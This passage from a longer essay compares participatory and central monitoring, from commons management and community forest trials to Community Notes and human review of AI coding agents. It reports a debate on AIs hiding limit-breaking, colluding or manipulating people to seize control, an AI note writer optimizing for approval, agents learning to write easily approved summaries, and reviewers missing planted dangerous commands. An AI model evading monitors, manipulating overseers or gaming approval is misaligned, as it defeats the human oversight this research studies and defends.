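In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argues that official plans depend on practical knowledge that the planners leave out. He points to the work-to-rule strike, in which workers can nearly halt production by following the rules exactly. Usually they fill the gaps in the rules with tricks and adjustments, as the technicians did when they rearranged the heart-surgery monitor.

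In a passage quoted by Cox, Scott calls tunnel vision a "great advantage" for some purposes because it brings a few features of a complicated situation into focus. He doesn't claim that people can govern by local knowledge alone. A nurse knows a great deal about one ward, but may need national figures to find out that its infection rate is unusually high.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures or irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed features that the long-lasting arrangements had in common. One was that the monitors used the resource themselves or were accountable to those who did.

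Irrigation shows why this can work. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer arrives early and makes sure the current one stops on time, while the current farmer makes sure the next one doesn't start too soon. This takes very little extra effort because both have to be there anyway. They also avoid the problem Mackworth's volunteers had with the clock, because they watch for a few minutes, when cheating is most likely, and their own water is at stake.

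Ostrom's principle allows paid guards or machines. A water meter could satisfy it if the farmers chose the meter and could check its readings and replace it. But the principle protects only those who count as users. Farmers who monitor each other carefully may still agree to take so much water that a town downstream runs short.

Managing larger resources usually involves governments as well as local users. *Adaptive Co-Management for Social-Ecological Complexity* (Armitage, Plummer and colleagues, 2009) describes an approach that combines two older ones, co-management and adaptive management. Co-management means that the government shares authority with the people who use a resource. In adaptive management, managers treat their policies partly as experiments and adjust them based on the results.

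Their main example is narwhal hunting in Nunavut, Canada. Local hunters' organisations work with regional wildlife organisations and a territorial management board, while a national department keeps legal authority. Information can therefore pass from hunters to the national government. In practice, formal procedures have made it harder for Inuit to take part in decisions, and the size of narwhal stocks that cross borders remains uncertain.

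### The case against participation

Local people don't all have the same interests, and the most powerful may take over a scheme meant to serve everyone and run it for their own benefit, which researchers call elite capture. Lucas (2016), in *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra*, found village officials who monopolised the planning and management of projects designed to include other villagers. Some members of the elite used their control to benefit the wider community, so elite control doesn't always lead to elite capture.

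Outside money can make the problem worse. *New scenarios of non-violent conflict in indigenous communities*, a study of forest conservation projects in the Colombian Amazon, warns that outside intervention and the benefits it brings can weaken a community's shared norms. Leaders may take control of decisions or keep money meant for the whole group. *The Local Turn* adds that the burden of conservation tends to fall on the people who depend most on the resource and have the least power to object.

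Capture also damages monitoring. If the village head chooses the monitors, they may report poor families who collect firewood and ignore a relative who sells timber. An outside inspector would know the forest less well but might find it easier to report the relative. Someone therefore still needs to check the work of local monitors.

Participation is also slow. Armitage and colleagues estimate that it may take a decade or more to build enough trust for adaptive co-management to run well, while a broken promise or an unexpected restriction can destroy that trust quickly. Central command will often work better in emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or an approaching wildfire, when there is no time to hold meetings or build trust. People can still take part beforehand by agreeing who will give orders, and afterwards by reviewing what happened.

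Some resources are also too large or mobile for a participatory approach. Armitage and colleagues list ten conditions for success, including a clearly defined resource that stays more or less in one place, small-scale use, clear property rights, adequate training and committed leaders. They think a scheme must meet all ten to some extent. Even the main example, narwhals, does not fully meet the first condition, because narwhals migrate across borders. If each condition held in 80% of places, independently of the others, only about 11% would meet all ten. The conditions probably occur together more often than this, but the list still suggests that good opportunities are limited.

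Adaptive management has a discouraging record too. Allen and Gunderson (2011), in *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management*, write that attempts to use it have "failed more often than not" and that it suits only some problems. This is indirect evidence about participation, because an agency can experiment with its policies without sharing power. But participatory schemes that rely on learning from experiments will probably face some of the same difficulties.

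In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, Holling and Sundstrom (2015) blame the failures of adaptive management on poor implementation rather than on the idea itself. In the Florida Everglades, scientists came to understand the wetland well, but the planned experiments were lost because four levels of government were involved and no respected leader could hold the project together. Projects in the forests of New Brunswick and the wetlands around Kristianstad in Sweden did better, and each had a leader who stayed with it. Holling helped invent adaptive management, so he has a reason to defend it. If it works only with an exceptional leader who stays for years, the method is partly at fault too.

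Despite these objections, control-based oversight isn't always the safer choice. Powerful people can capture a central agency too, and the agency can be slow to notice that its policy has failed. But Armitage and colleagues themselves say that enforced regulations and protected areas are still necessary. Field trials, which the next section describes, can show whether participation improves results in particular places.

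### The same dispute about AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a participatory approach to overseeing AI. In a talk at Google DeepMind, published as *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang argues that people may not be able to supervise a powerful AI from outside, because if it worked thousands of times faster than they did, its mistakes could spread before anybody understood them. Tang also rejects a future in which such an AI looks after humanity from above, as a gardener tends a garden.

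Tang would prefer many smaller AIs, each devoted to one place or community, and calls them *kami* after the Shinto spirits of particular rivers or forests. A proposal called the "6-Pack of Care" describes how to design and govern them, based on the philosopher Joan Tronto's work on the ethics of care:

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Find out what the people closest to a problem have noticed |
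| Responsibility | Make commitments that others can check |
| Competence | Show that the system works safely |
| Responsiveness | Let affected people challenge decisions and get mistakes corrected |
| Solidarity | Make it easy and worthwhile to cooperate |
| Symbiosis | Keep each AI local and limited |

Under the last principle, developers would limit an AI's resources and give it an expiry date rather than rely on its modesty, and it would need new democratic approval to take on a wider role. The AIs would follow shared rules, and a national AI would step in only when a local one couldn't solve a problem. Tang has some experience with large-scale participation, including a citizens' assembly on scam advertisements in Taiwan.

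Tang distinguishes making an AI loyal to the person or company it works for ("vertical alignment") from helping many people and AIs cooperate ("horizontal alignment"). Success at vertical alignment could make horizontal alignment harder. One commenter on the talk imagined a tax software company whose perfectly loyal AI helps it lobby against simpler tax returns. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents its approach as a complement to other alignment work.

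The main objection came from an AI safety researcher known online as plex, who argues that competition would gradually favour AIs that devoted less to caring for people and more to gaining power. Tang and plex discussed this in the comments on the talk and then in a conversation published in October 2025 by SayIt, an archive of transcripts.

An AI that ignores the limits doesn't have to grow much faster than the others to overtake them. Suppose cooperative AIs control 99% of all resources and grow by 5% a month, while the AI that ignores the limits starts with 1% and grows by 10%. After just over eight years, it would control more than all the others combined. A rule that every AI must look after people might not prevent this, because plex expects competing AIs to meet such a rule using as few resources as they can.

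plex also doubts that the limits would last. A capable AI that can modify itself has reasons to become more capable, and AIs that build their successors might fail to pass on the qualities that made them safe. Several AIs could also make a deal that left people out. And participation works only if people can form their own opinions, whereas a much more capable AI could manipulate them into asking for what it already wanted. In that case, the AI could do everything its community asked and still be in control.

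Tang agrees that an AI that pursues its goals without limit beats more modest ones by default, and that one powerful rule-breaker could defeat a well-run community if nobody could punish it. Tang proposes changing the conditions under which AIs compete by developing technologies that make defence easier than attack. A rule-breaker then couldn't simply overpower its neighbours, and cooperation could become the better strategy. Tang would also start with today's AIs, which are easier to control, and use them to help people make decisions together before building anything more powerful. plex liked every step of this plan except the last, creating the kami.

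They also disagreed about whether the world could give up a profitable technology. Tang cited Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex replied that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements, and that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. Tang answered that the international treaty set a deadline before the alternatives were affordable at scale, which forced companies to develop them. This is good evidence that governments can restrict a profitable product. But a treaty with binding deadlines is a control-based measure, so the example supports Tang's shared rules more than the local AIs that would operate under them.

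By the end, both wanted a stable top-level arrangement that would prevent disasters and leave people free to run their own affairs under it, rather than pure control or pure participation. They disagreed about whether anyone could build and enforce it in time. In the growth example, the cooperative AIs could cancel the rule-breaker's advantage by taking away about 4.5% of its resources each month. But they would have to identify the rule-breaker while they were still strong enough to act, and plex thinks it is much easier for an AI to hide that it is breaking the limits than for others to find out.

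## Does participatory monitoring work?

The communities Ostrom studied had kept up their own monitoring for generations. They may have been unusually cooperative from the start, so their success can't show what would happen if an outside organisation introduced monitoring elsewhere. To find that out, researchers have to choose at random which communities get it.

### Trials in six countries

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reported coordinated trials in 747 communities. Governments or non-governmental organisations introduced monitoring in 400 of them, and the other 347 served as a comparison. Purohit's research brief of the same title describes the sites and measures.

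| Country | Resource and main threat | Main measure | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater: drought and overuse | Electricity used by wells | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities: pollution | Pollutants in the water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater: drought and overuse | Electricity used by wells, water quality | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest: cutting by residents | Deforestation | 60 | 60 |
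| Peru | Forest: extraction by outsiders | Deforestation | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest: cutting by residents | Deforestation, forest quality | 60 | 50 |

At every site, the organisers trained and paid local monitors for 12 to 15 months and passed the findings on to other residents. Across the six sites combined, monitoring reduced overuse and damage, and left residents better informed about the resource and more satisfied with it. Slough and colleagues call all these effects modest. The reduction in overuse and damage is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.005) and was largest where the problem had been worst. The main measures were physical, so monitors couldn't improve the result just by writing favourable reports.

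At least 80% of the communities in five countries kept monitoring in every quarter of the year, but this wasn't the case in Brazil. Purohit says the organisers there had a weaker local presence and the water-level sensors didn't work in every community. According to *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, communities were also less likely to start monitoring if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. This is awkward for advocates of participation, because communities that can't coordinate may also need help to manage their water.

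The comparison communities received no new monitoring, so the trials show that monitoring by residents is better than leaving things as they were, but not that it is better than using paid outside inspectors. The trials also tested only part of a participatory approach. Residents did the observing and had some say in the response, but outsiders decided to set up the monitoring programme and paid for it.

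### Satellite alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

The Peruvian trial combined local monitors with automated satellite monitoring. Peru's government runs a system that detects lost tree cover in satellite images, but its alerts rarely reached the people who lived in the forest. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) studied a programme that sent the alerts to indigenous communities every month. Each community chose three monitors, who learned to use a smartphone map and were paid to patrol monthly. The community then decided whether to confront intruders itself or call the authorities.

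The organisers drew lots in front of leaders of the indigenous federations to assign 39 communities to the programme and 37 to the comparison group. Three of the 39 never took part. One made much of its living from timber and wasn't interested, and the other two were so close to illegal activity that staff couldn't reach them safely. Slough and colleagues still counted all three in the programme group, which keeps the comparison fair.

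| Period and communities | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year, all communities | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| Second year, all communities | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |
| First year, half at higher risk | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |

The Rainforest Foundation's American branch designed and ran the programme, and the foundation announced that deforestation fell by 52% in the first year and 21% in the second. These percentages are central estimates, and all three intervals in the table include zero. The first-year interval extends to a reduction of 19.4 hectares, which is more than the roughly 16 hectares that comparison communities lost on average. Most communities lost little forest and a few lost a great deal, so those few had a large influence on the result.

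The reduction occurred almost entirely in the higher-risk half, which makes sense because patrols can only prevent clearing that would otherwise have happened. The effect was weaker in the second year, perhaps partly because a government campaign against coca growing seems to have reduced losses in some of the worst-affected comparison communities. If so, outside enforcement had some of the effect the patrols had the year before.

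The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the patrols, because every community in the programme received both, along with training and pay. Separating them would have required two more groups, one with alerts but no paid patrols and one with paid patrols but no alerts. Splitting the 76 communities four ways would have left 19 in each group, and the estimates were already imprecise with two. Slough and colleagues note that there is no evidence that alert systems alone have reduced deforestation in Latin America or worldwide. This suggests that somebody has to respond to the alerts, but paid patrols might have done just as well without them.

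The monitors got better at finding damage. Over the first year, their monthly reports of deforestation doubled, although they patrolled no further than before. They may have learned where to look from the alerts, from walking through the forest, or both. Their patrols could also find clearings too small to detect in the satellite images, whose pixels are 30 metres across. But the trial measured success with satellite data, so it would have missed any gain from stopping small clearings and any switch by loggers from large clearings to small ones.

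The programme reduced other residents' participation. In a survey after a year, people in the programme communities offered less money for community patrols (by about 0.27 standard deviations) and relied less on meetings and shared patrols for information about the forest (by about 0.33). Many now saw the forest as the monitors' responsibility, and 91% could name at least one monitor. Slough and colleagues call this "bureaucratization" and think it may explain why the programme worked, since volunteer patrols suffer when everyone relies on others to do the patrolling. But if the pay stopped, a community might no longer have paid monitors or the habit of patrolling together.

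### Do villagers count as well as scientists?

To test whether local people can monitor forests accurately, Finn Danielsen and other researchers compared their records with scientists' records at 34 sites in Madagascar, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Tanzania. For two and a half years, 128 local people and 7 scientists separately recorded 39 kinds of birds, 24 kinds of mammals and 5 ways people used the forest. Most of the local people had no more than a primary education and two or three days of training, while each scientist had at least ten years of field experience, according to Mongabay's *Study finds local people do forest monitoring as well as scientists* (2015). When the two groups surveyed nearly the same places at nearly the same times, their 5,804 pairs of records gave similar estimates of abundance and trends.

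In *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring*, Danielsen, Enghoff and colleagues (2021) review this test and four others, and warn that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both groups could be missing the same animals. In Australia, Indigenous people and scientists surveyed the same lizards but found different ones, and the Indigenous people found more of the shy lizards that were hard to see. If researchers had treated the scientists' count as the truth, the extra lizards would have looked like mistakes.

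Close agreement also means that the villagers' counts add little to the scientists' counts, so villagers who match the scientists are valuable mainly because they are cheaper and already there. By contrast, carers' worry at Monash Health helped to predict intensive care even after adjustment for the child's vital signs. Villagers' knowledge may add more where scientists have no data. In Greenland, local people described trends in 24 natural resources. Scientific reports agreed on 12 and disagreed on 2, but for the other 10 there was nothing to compare.

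Local monitoring also seems to lead to quicker decisions. In 23 Tanzanian communities, residents proposed 181 changes to forest management within ten months, and village committees had already carried out three-quarters of them. All but two of the communities addressed what scientists had separately identified as the most serious threats to their forests. In a review of published monitoring systems, decisions came at least three to nine times faster when local people collected and interpreted the data than when scientists did everything. But the local decisions covered much smaller areas, while the scientists' monitoring informed regional, national or international policy.

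A comparison in eight protected areas in the Philippines comes closer to testing participation against central monitoring. For about the same government spending, methods that involved local people led to far more management changes than methods that only staff used. However, the local people kept field diaries and held group discussions, while the staff took photographs from fixed points and counted animals along set routes. A discussion group is probably more likely to propose a new rule than someone taking photographs, whether the people involved are locals or staff. Danielsen and colleagues also counted management changes rather than measuring their effects on animals or trees, and many new rules may do little good.

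Local monitors can also have reasons to report falsely. If a community receives payments or hunting rights only while wildlife is plentiful, its members gain by reporting more animals than they saw. Danielsen and colleagues recommend random spot checks, which restore some outside control. Honest reporting can be dangerous too. *Community Monitoring of Natural Resource Systems and the Environment* (Danielsen, Eicken and colleagues, 2022) reports that people increasingly harass local monitors and sometimes kill them, and that governments often don't respond to what the monitors find.

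### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Online platforms can involve far more people than a village can, but those people may disagree about what counts as a problem. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add missing facts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

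A simple vote would let the larger side win. The algorithm instead tries to explain each rating by separating a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe this method, called matrix factorisation. In its basic form, the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

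Here $\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint, $f_n$ is how much the note appeals to that viewpoint, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the average rating is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ninety users at +1 call note A helpful, and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$, so note A's helpfulness score is zero despite 90% approval. Note B has fifty raters from each side, and 70% of each group call it helpful. It gets $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.2$, so it ranks above note A even though it has less overall support.

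This rule selects notes by agreement across viewpoints, so it may reject an accurate note that one side dislikes or accept a false one if both sides share a mistake. De and colleagues also cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes on these topics in which 97% were entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that a note reduces later reposts by 46%, or the spread of a misleading post by 62%. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but other researchers produced these figures.

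Most notes come too late to have their full effect. A post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by the time a note appears, according to research summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). If the note then cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, total engagement falls by only about 9%, and even a 62% cut reduces the total by only about 12%. This rough calculation from averages helps explain how notes can work well on individual posts while, as *Needs More Ratings* also reports, the programme's gradual introduction only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

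Of the posts for which somebody has proposed a note, 91% never show one. Some of those posts presumably didn't need a note, so this isn't the share of misleading posts that the system misses. Still, raters usually fail to reach a decision. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a decision, 10.4% were rated helpful overall, 9.0% were rated unhelpful, and about 80% were undecided.

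A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of all undecided notes have fewer. These notes are undecided because too few people have rated them, not because raters disagree. X could show more notes by requiring less agreement, but it would probably also show more bad ones. This is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and with Community Notes, X has chosen to miss many problems in order to raise few false alarms.

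### Notes by AI, ratings by people

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people's ratings still determine which ones it shows. An AI writer must first pass quality checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Without such limits, AI writers could easily propose more notes than people have time to rate.

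The most productive AI writer is SpaceXAI's Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI, 30% had notes only from people, and the rest had both. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer joined.

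Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. This is mostly convincing, but people may also have started to write less. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, everyone else was producing about 89 successful notes for every 100 that people had produced a year earlier. The figures come from different months, and volunteers might have lost interest anyway. But the Community Writer proposed a note before other writers did on 60% of posts, and someone who finds a decent note has little reason to write another.

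The Community Writer learns from earlier ratings and deletes its own notes that seem unlikely to succeed. This saves the raters' time, but it also optimizes the AI for approval. The AI can raise its success rate by avoiding topics on which an accurate note would divide people. De and colleagues cite evidence that notes already tend to cover topics that are easy to check. AI writers could make that worse even if all their notes were true.

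Other AI writers are less successful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test in which 13% of an AI's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of people's notes. The AI's successful notes also took longer to reach that status, with a median of 7.4 hours against 5.9. But raters judged a smaller share of the AI's notes unhelpful (1.1% against 4.1%), and the average helpfulness scores were about the same. The AI had to submit its notes later, which gave them less time to collect ratings, so the test doesn't show that it wrote worse notes. Its success rate was below the human average but higher than that of 85% of the human writers, because a minority of very successful people raise the average.

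In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and revises after people rate them and suggest changes. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The AI was more likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context than other kinds of suggestion, and it rarely adopted subjective opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Human feedback generally made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim.

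Even so, X showed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, again partly because they received too few ratings. Most Collaborative Notes were also on posts that had attracted no other notes, and these posts may have been harder to write about or less interesting to raters. The comparison so far can't show that collaboration makes notes worse. These studies also can't show whether people choose notes better than an AI would, because people did the rating in every case.

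### Public participation in AI

Governments and AI companies have also asked the public how AI should behave or be regulated. In Taiwan in 2024, 447 citizens took part in an online assembly at 44 tables. Its official subject was information integrity, as the title of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* shows, though people often describe it more narrowly as an assembly on scam advertising. The participants discussed how far large platforms should regulate themselves and how far the government should oversee them.

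Moda planned to use the assembly participants' views in its AI policy and then hold a meeting of interested organisations. In July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements quickly and verify who pays for them, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime*. The assembly may have helped to build support for the law, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Even if scam advertisements declined afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether public participation had made a difference, since the same law might have worked just as well without an assembly.

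An experiment with language models allows a more direct comparison. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system's behaviour and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers grouped the most popular proposals and rewrote them as a list of principles, called a constitution. They trained one model on this constitution and another on one written by the AI company Anthropic.

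The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the publicly guided model showed less social bias. So a company can apparently let the public choose principles without making its model less capable. But general tests don't measure how often the model followed each principle the public chose, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated this.

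*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but criticizes it as a kind of majority rule, in which the most popular principles would govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them. A rule like the one in Community Notes could protect minorities better by requiring support from groups that usually disagree, though it might also exclude principles that matter greatly to only one group.

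The participants in Taiwan and in Huang and colleagues' experiment mainly helped to set rules, as in most public exercises on AI so far. Unlike the Peruvian monitors, who patrol every month, and the people on X who judge new notes every day, they had no continuing role in checking whether platforms or models followed the rules. These exercises therefore provide little evidence about participatory monitoring.

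Monitoring could continue through an automated test based on public goals. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public chooses broad objectives, experts write detailed rules to meet them, and a program uses those rules to score a model's responses. The program could run all the time at little cost. But it would check only what the experts had thought to include, and the public would have to trust that the rules still expressed what they had meant.

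The public could also do some of the checking. If the 1,000 Americans each rated ten responses a month, and each response needed ten ratings, as a note on X does, they could judge 1,000 responses a month. If one response in a thousand broke a principle, a random sample of that size would contain about one violation, and the raters might well miss it. Users could help by flagging bad responses, much as people on X request notes. But they would struggle to notice a problem such as bias, because someone who gets worse advice than others sees only their own conversation.

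## Can people or automated monitors keep watch over AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may edit files, run commands or send messages along the way. Its overseers therefore have to judge actions as well as words, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answers judge one reply at a time. Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from software development, where many people already work with them every day.

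### More than anyone can read

An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. If a reviewer needs half a minute to understand each one, an hour of the agent's work takes three hours to check. Five such agents create fifteen hours of checking for every hour they run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation. It can go unnoticed for a long time, because nothing looks wrong until a serious mistake gets past the reviewer.

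Agents often ask permission before they act, but the request may lack the information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few cases had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script may show only the script's name, so anyone who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

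The work can also be too hard for the reviewer to judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. They could consult GPT-4, an older language model that got 75% of the questions right, and were told it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

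Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people probably find the remaining ones harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than both the model alone and unaided people. They did better probably partly because they had some knowledge the model lacked. The doctors who treated bleeding patients likewise knew things the score didn't include, but a reviewer's advantage of this kind shrinks as models learn more.

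### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for their jobs. In the interviews, held in July and August 2025, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then sorted the answers into themes. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The sample was too small to show how common each practice is.

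| Stage | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving the task | Set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| While the agent worked | Occasionally glanced at its logs, or stopped it | Its explanations were unreliable, and corrections often failed |
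| Afterwards | Read the new code and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers didn't need to because they gave agents small tasks that took little time. Agents can now work for hours without a break, which makes watching more useful but also more tedious, and leaves more to review at the end.

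To cope with reviewing, the developers took four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a skim would reveal any problems. They also trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

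Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody has time to check everything. The first two can work well if a person has checked the plan and the tests, but they are circular if the agent wrote both and nobody checked them. The last is the most worrying because it reduces checking where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents is a good way to catch random errors, but not mistakes that both agents tend to make.

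A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) published *Let the Agent Do It?*, a larger study that focused on permission requests. They interviewed 18 people who worked with agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

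Many people focus on the requests that seem most dangerous. About 77% said they took more care when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as people recognise the dangerous requests.

People may be too confident that they can keep watch over AI agents. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to describe their understanding aloud, said it was partial or absent. Surveys also can't show whether people who say they read a request would notice if something was wrong with it.

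### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission and nearly every request is harmless, the user starts to approve requests by habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

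Mitchell and colleagues add a third step, in which poor oversight also affects the agent. If developers count approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without thinking. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed, though many AI systems do learn from users' reactions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

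Reviewers who approve 97% of requests may still be paying attention. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant dangerous requests, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to its own automated monitor, and its totals imply this breakdown:

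| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the monitor caught 89%. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's volunteers also got worse during a watch, but their performance declined much less. The testers had another reason to relax, because they had learned from every earlier request that requests were harmless.

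The table also allows a rough test for lost nuance. The monitor allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them, or 5%. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all requests. At that rate, people refusing commands at random would have refused three or four of the 116, so the testers showed little sign of noticing things the monitor missed. A system that blocked a command whenever the monitor or a tester rejected it would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the monitor alone.

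This is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, but it probably understates what careful users can do. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and they knew less than a project's owner would about what belonged in it. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the monitor to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the monitor blocked, and it has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less.

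Its figures from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated monitor. But users chose the mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer.

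There is less evidence that overseeing agents permanently damages people's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Anthropic data showing that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. These users may have stopped checking every step and learned when to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

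### Fewer requests, or better ones

Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day's work includes 10 dangerous actions. One filter sends the reviewer 20 requests that include 8 of them, and the reviewer catches three-quarters of those, or 6. Another filter sends 500 requests that include all 10, and the exhausted reviewer catches 30%, or 3. The first filter prevents twice as much harm even though the second is more sensitive. Nobody has yet measured the best balance between flagging more actions and preserving real reviewers' attention.

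People seem more willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the whole task before the agent starts, in words the user can understand, while a permission request may show one line of code. Some of the rejections must reflect changes of mind or taste, so the rate doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

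Another way to reduce requests is to let users write rules in advance, but an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, had discouraging results. In a simulated day of agent actions, 113 people either approved or rejected each action themselves, left the decisions to an AI model, or wrote rules about which consequences to allow. Those who wrote rules blocked fewer of the actions in which the agent went too far. They had told the system to ask them about most kinds of action, and they often approved when it did.

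Mitchell and colleagues suggest many other remedies:

- Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI.
- Companies could plant known errors, and give a reviewer who misses one a rest or more training.
- Someone who benefits from the agent's work should not be the only person who approves it.

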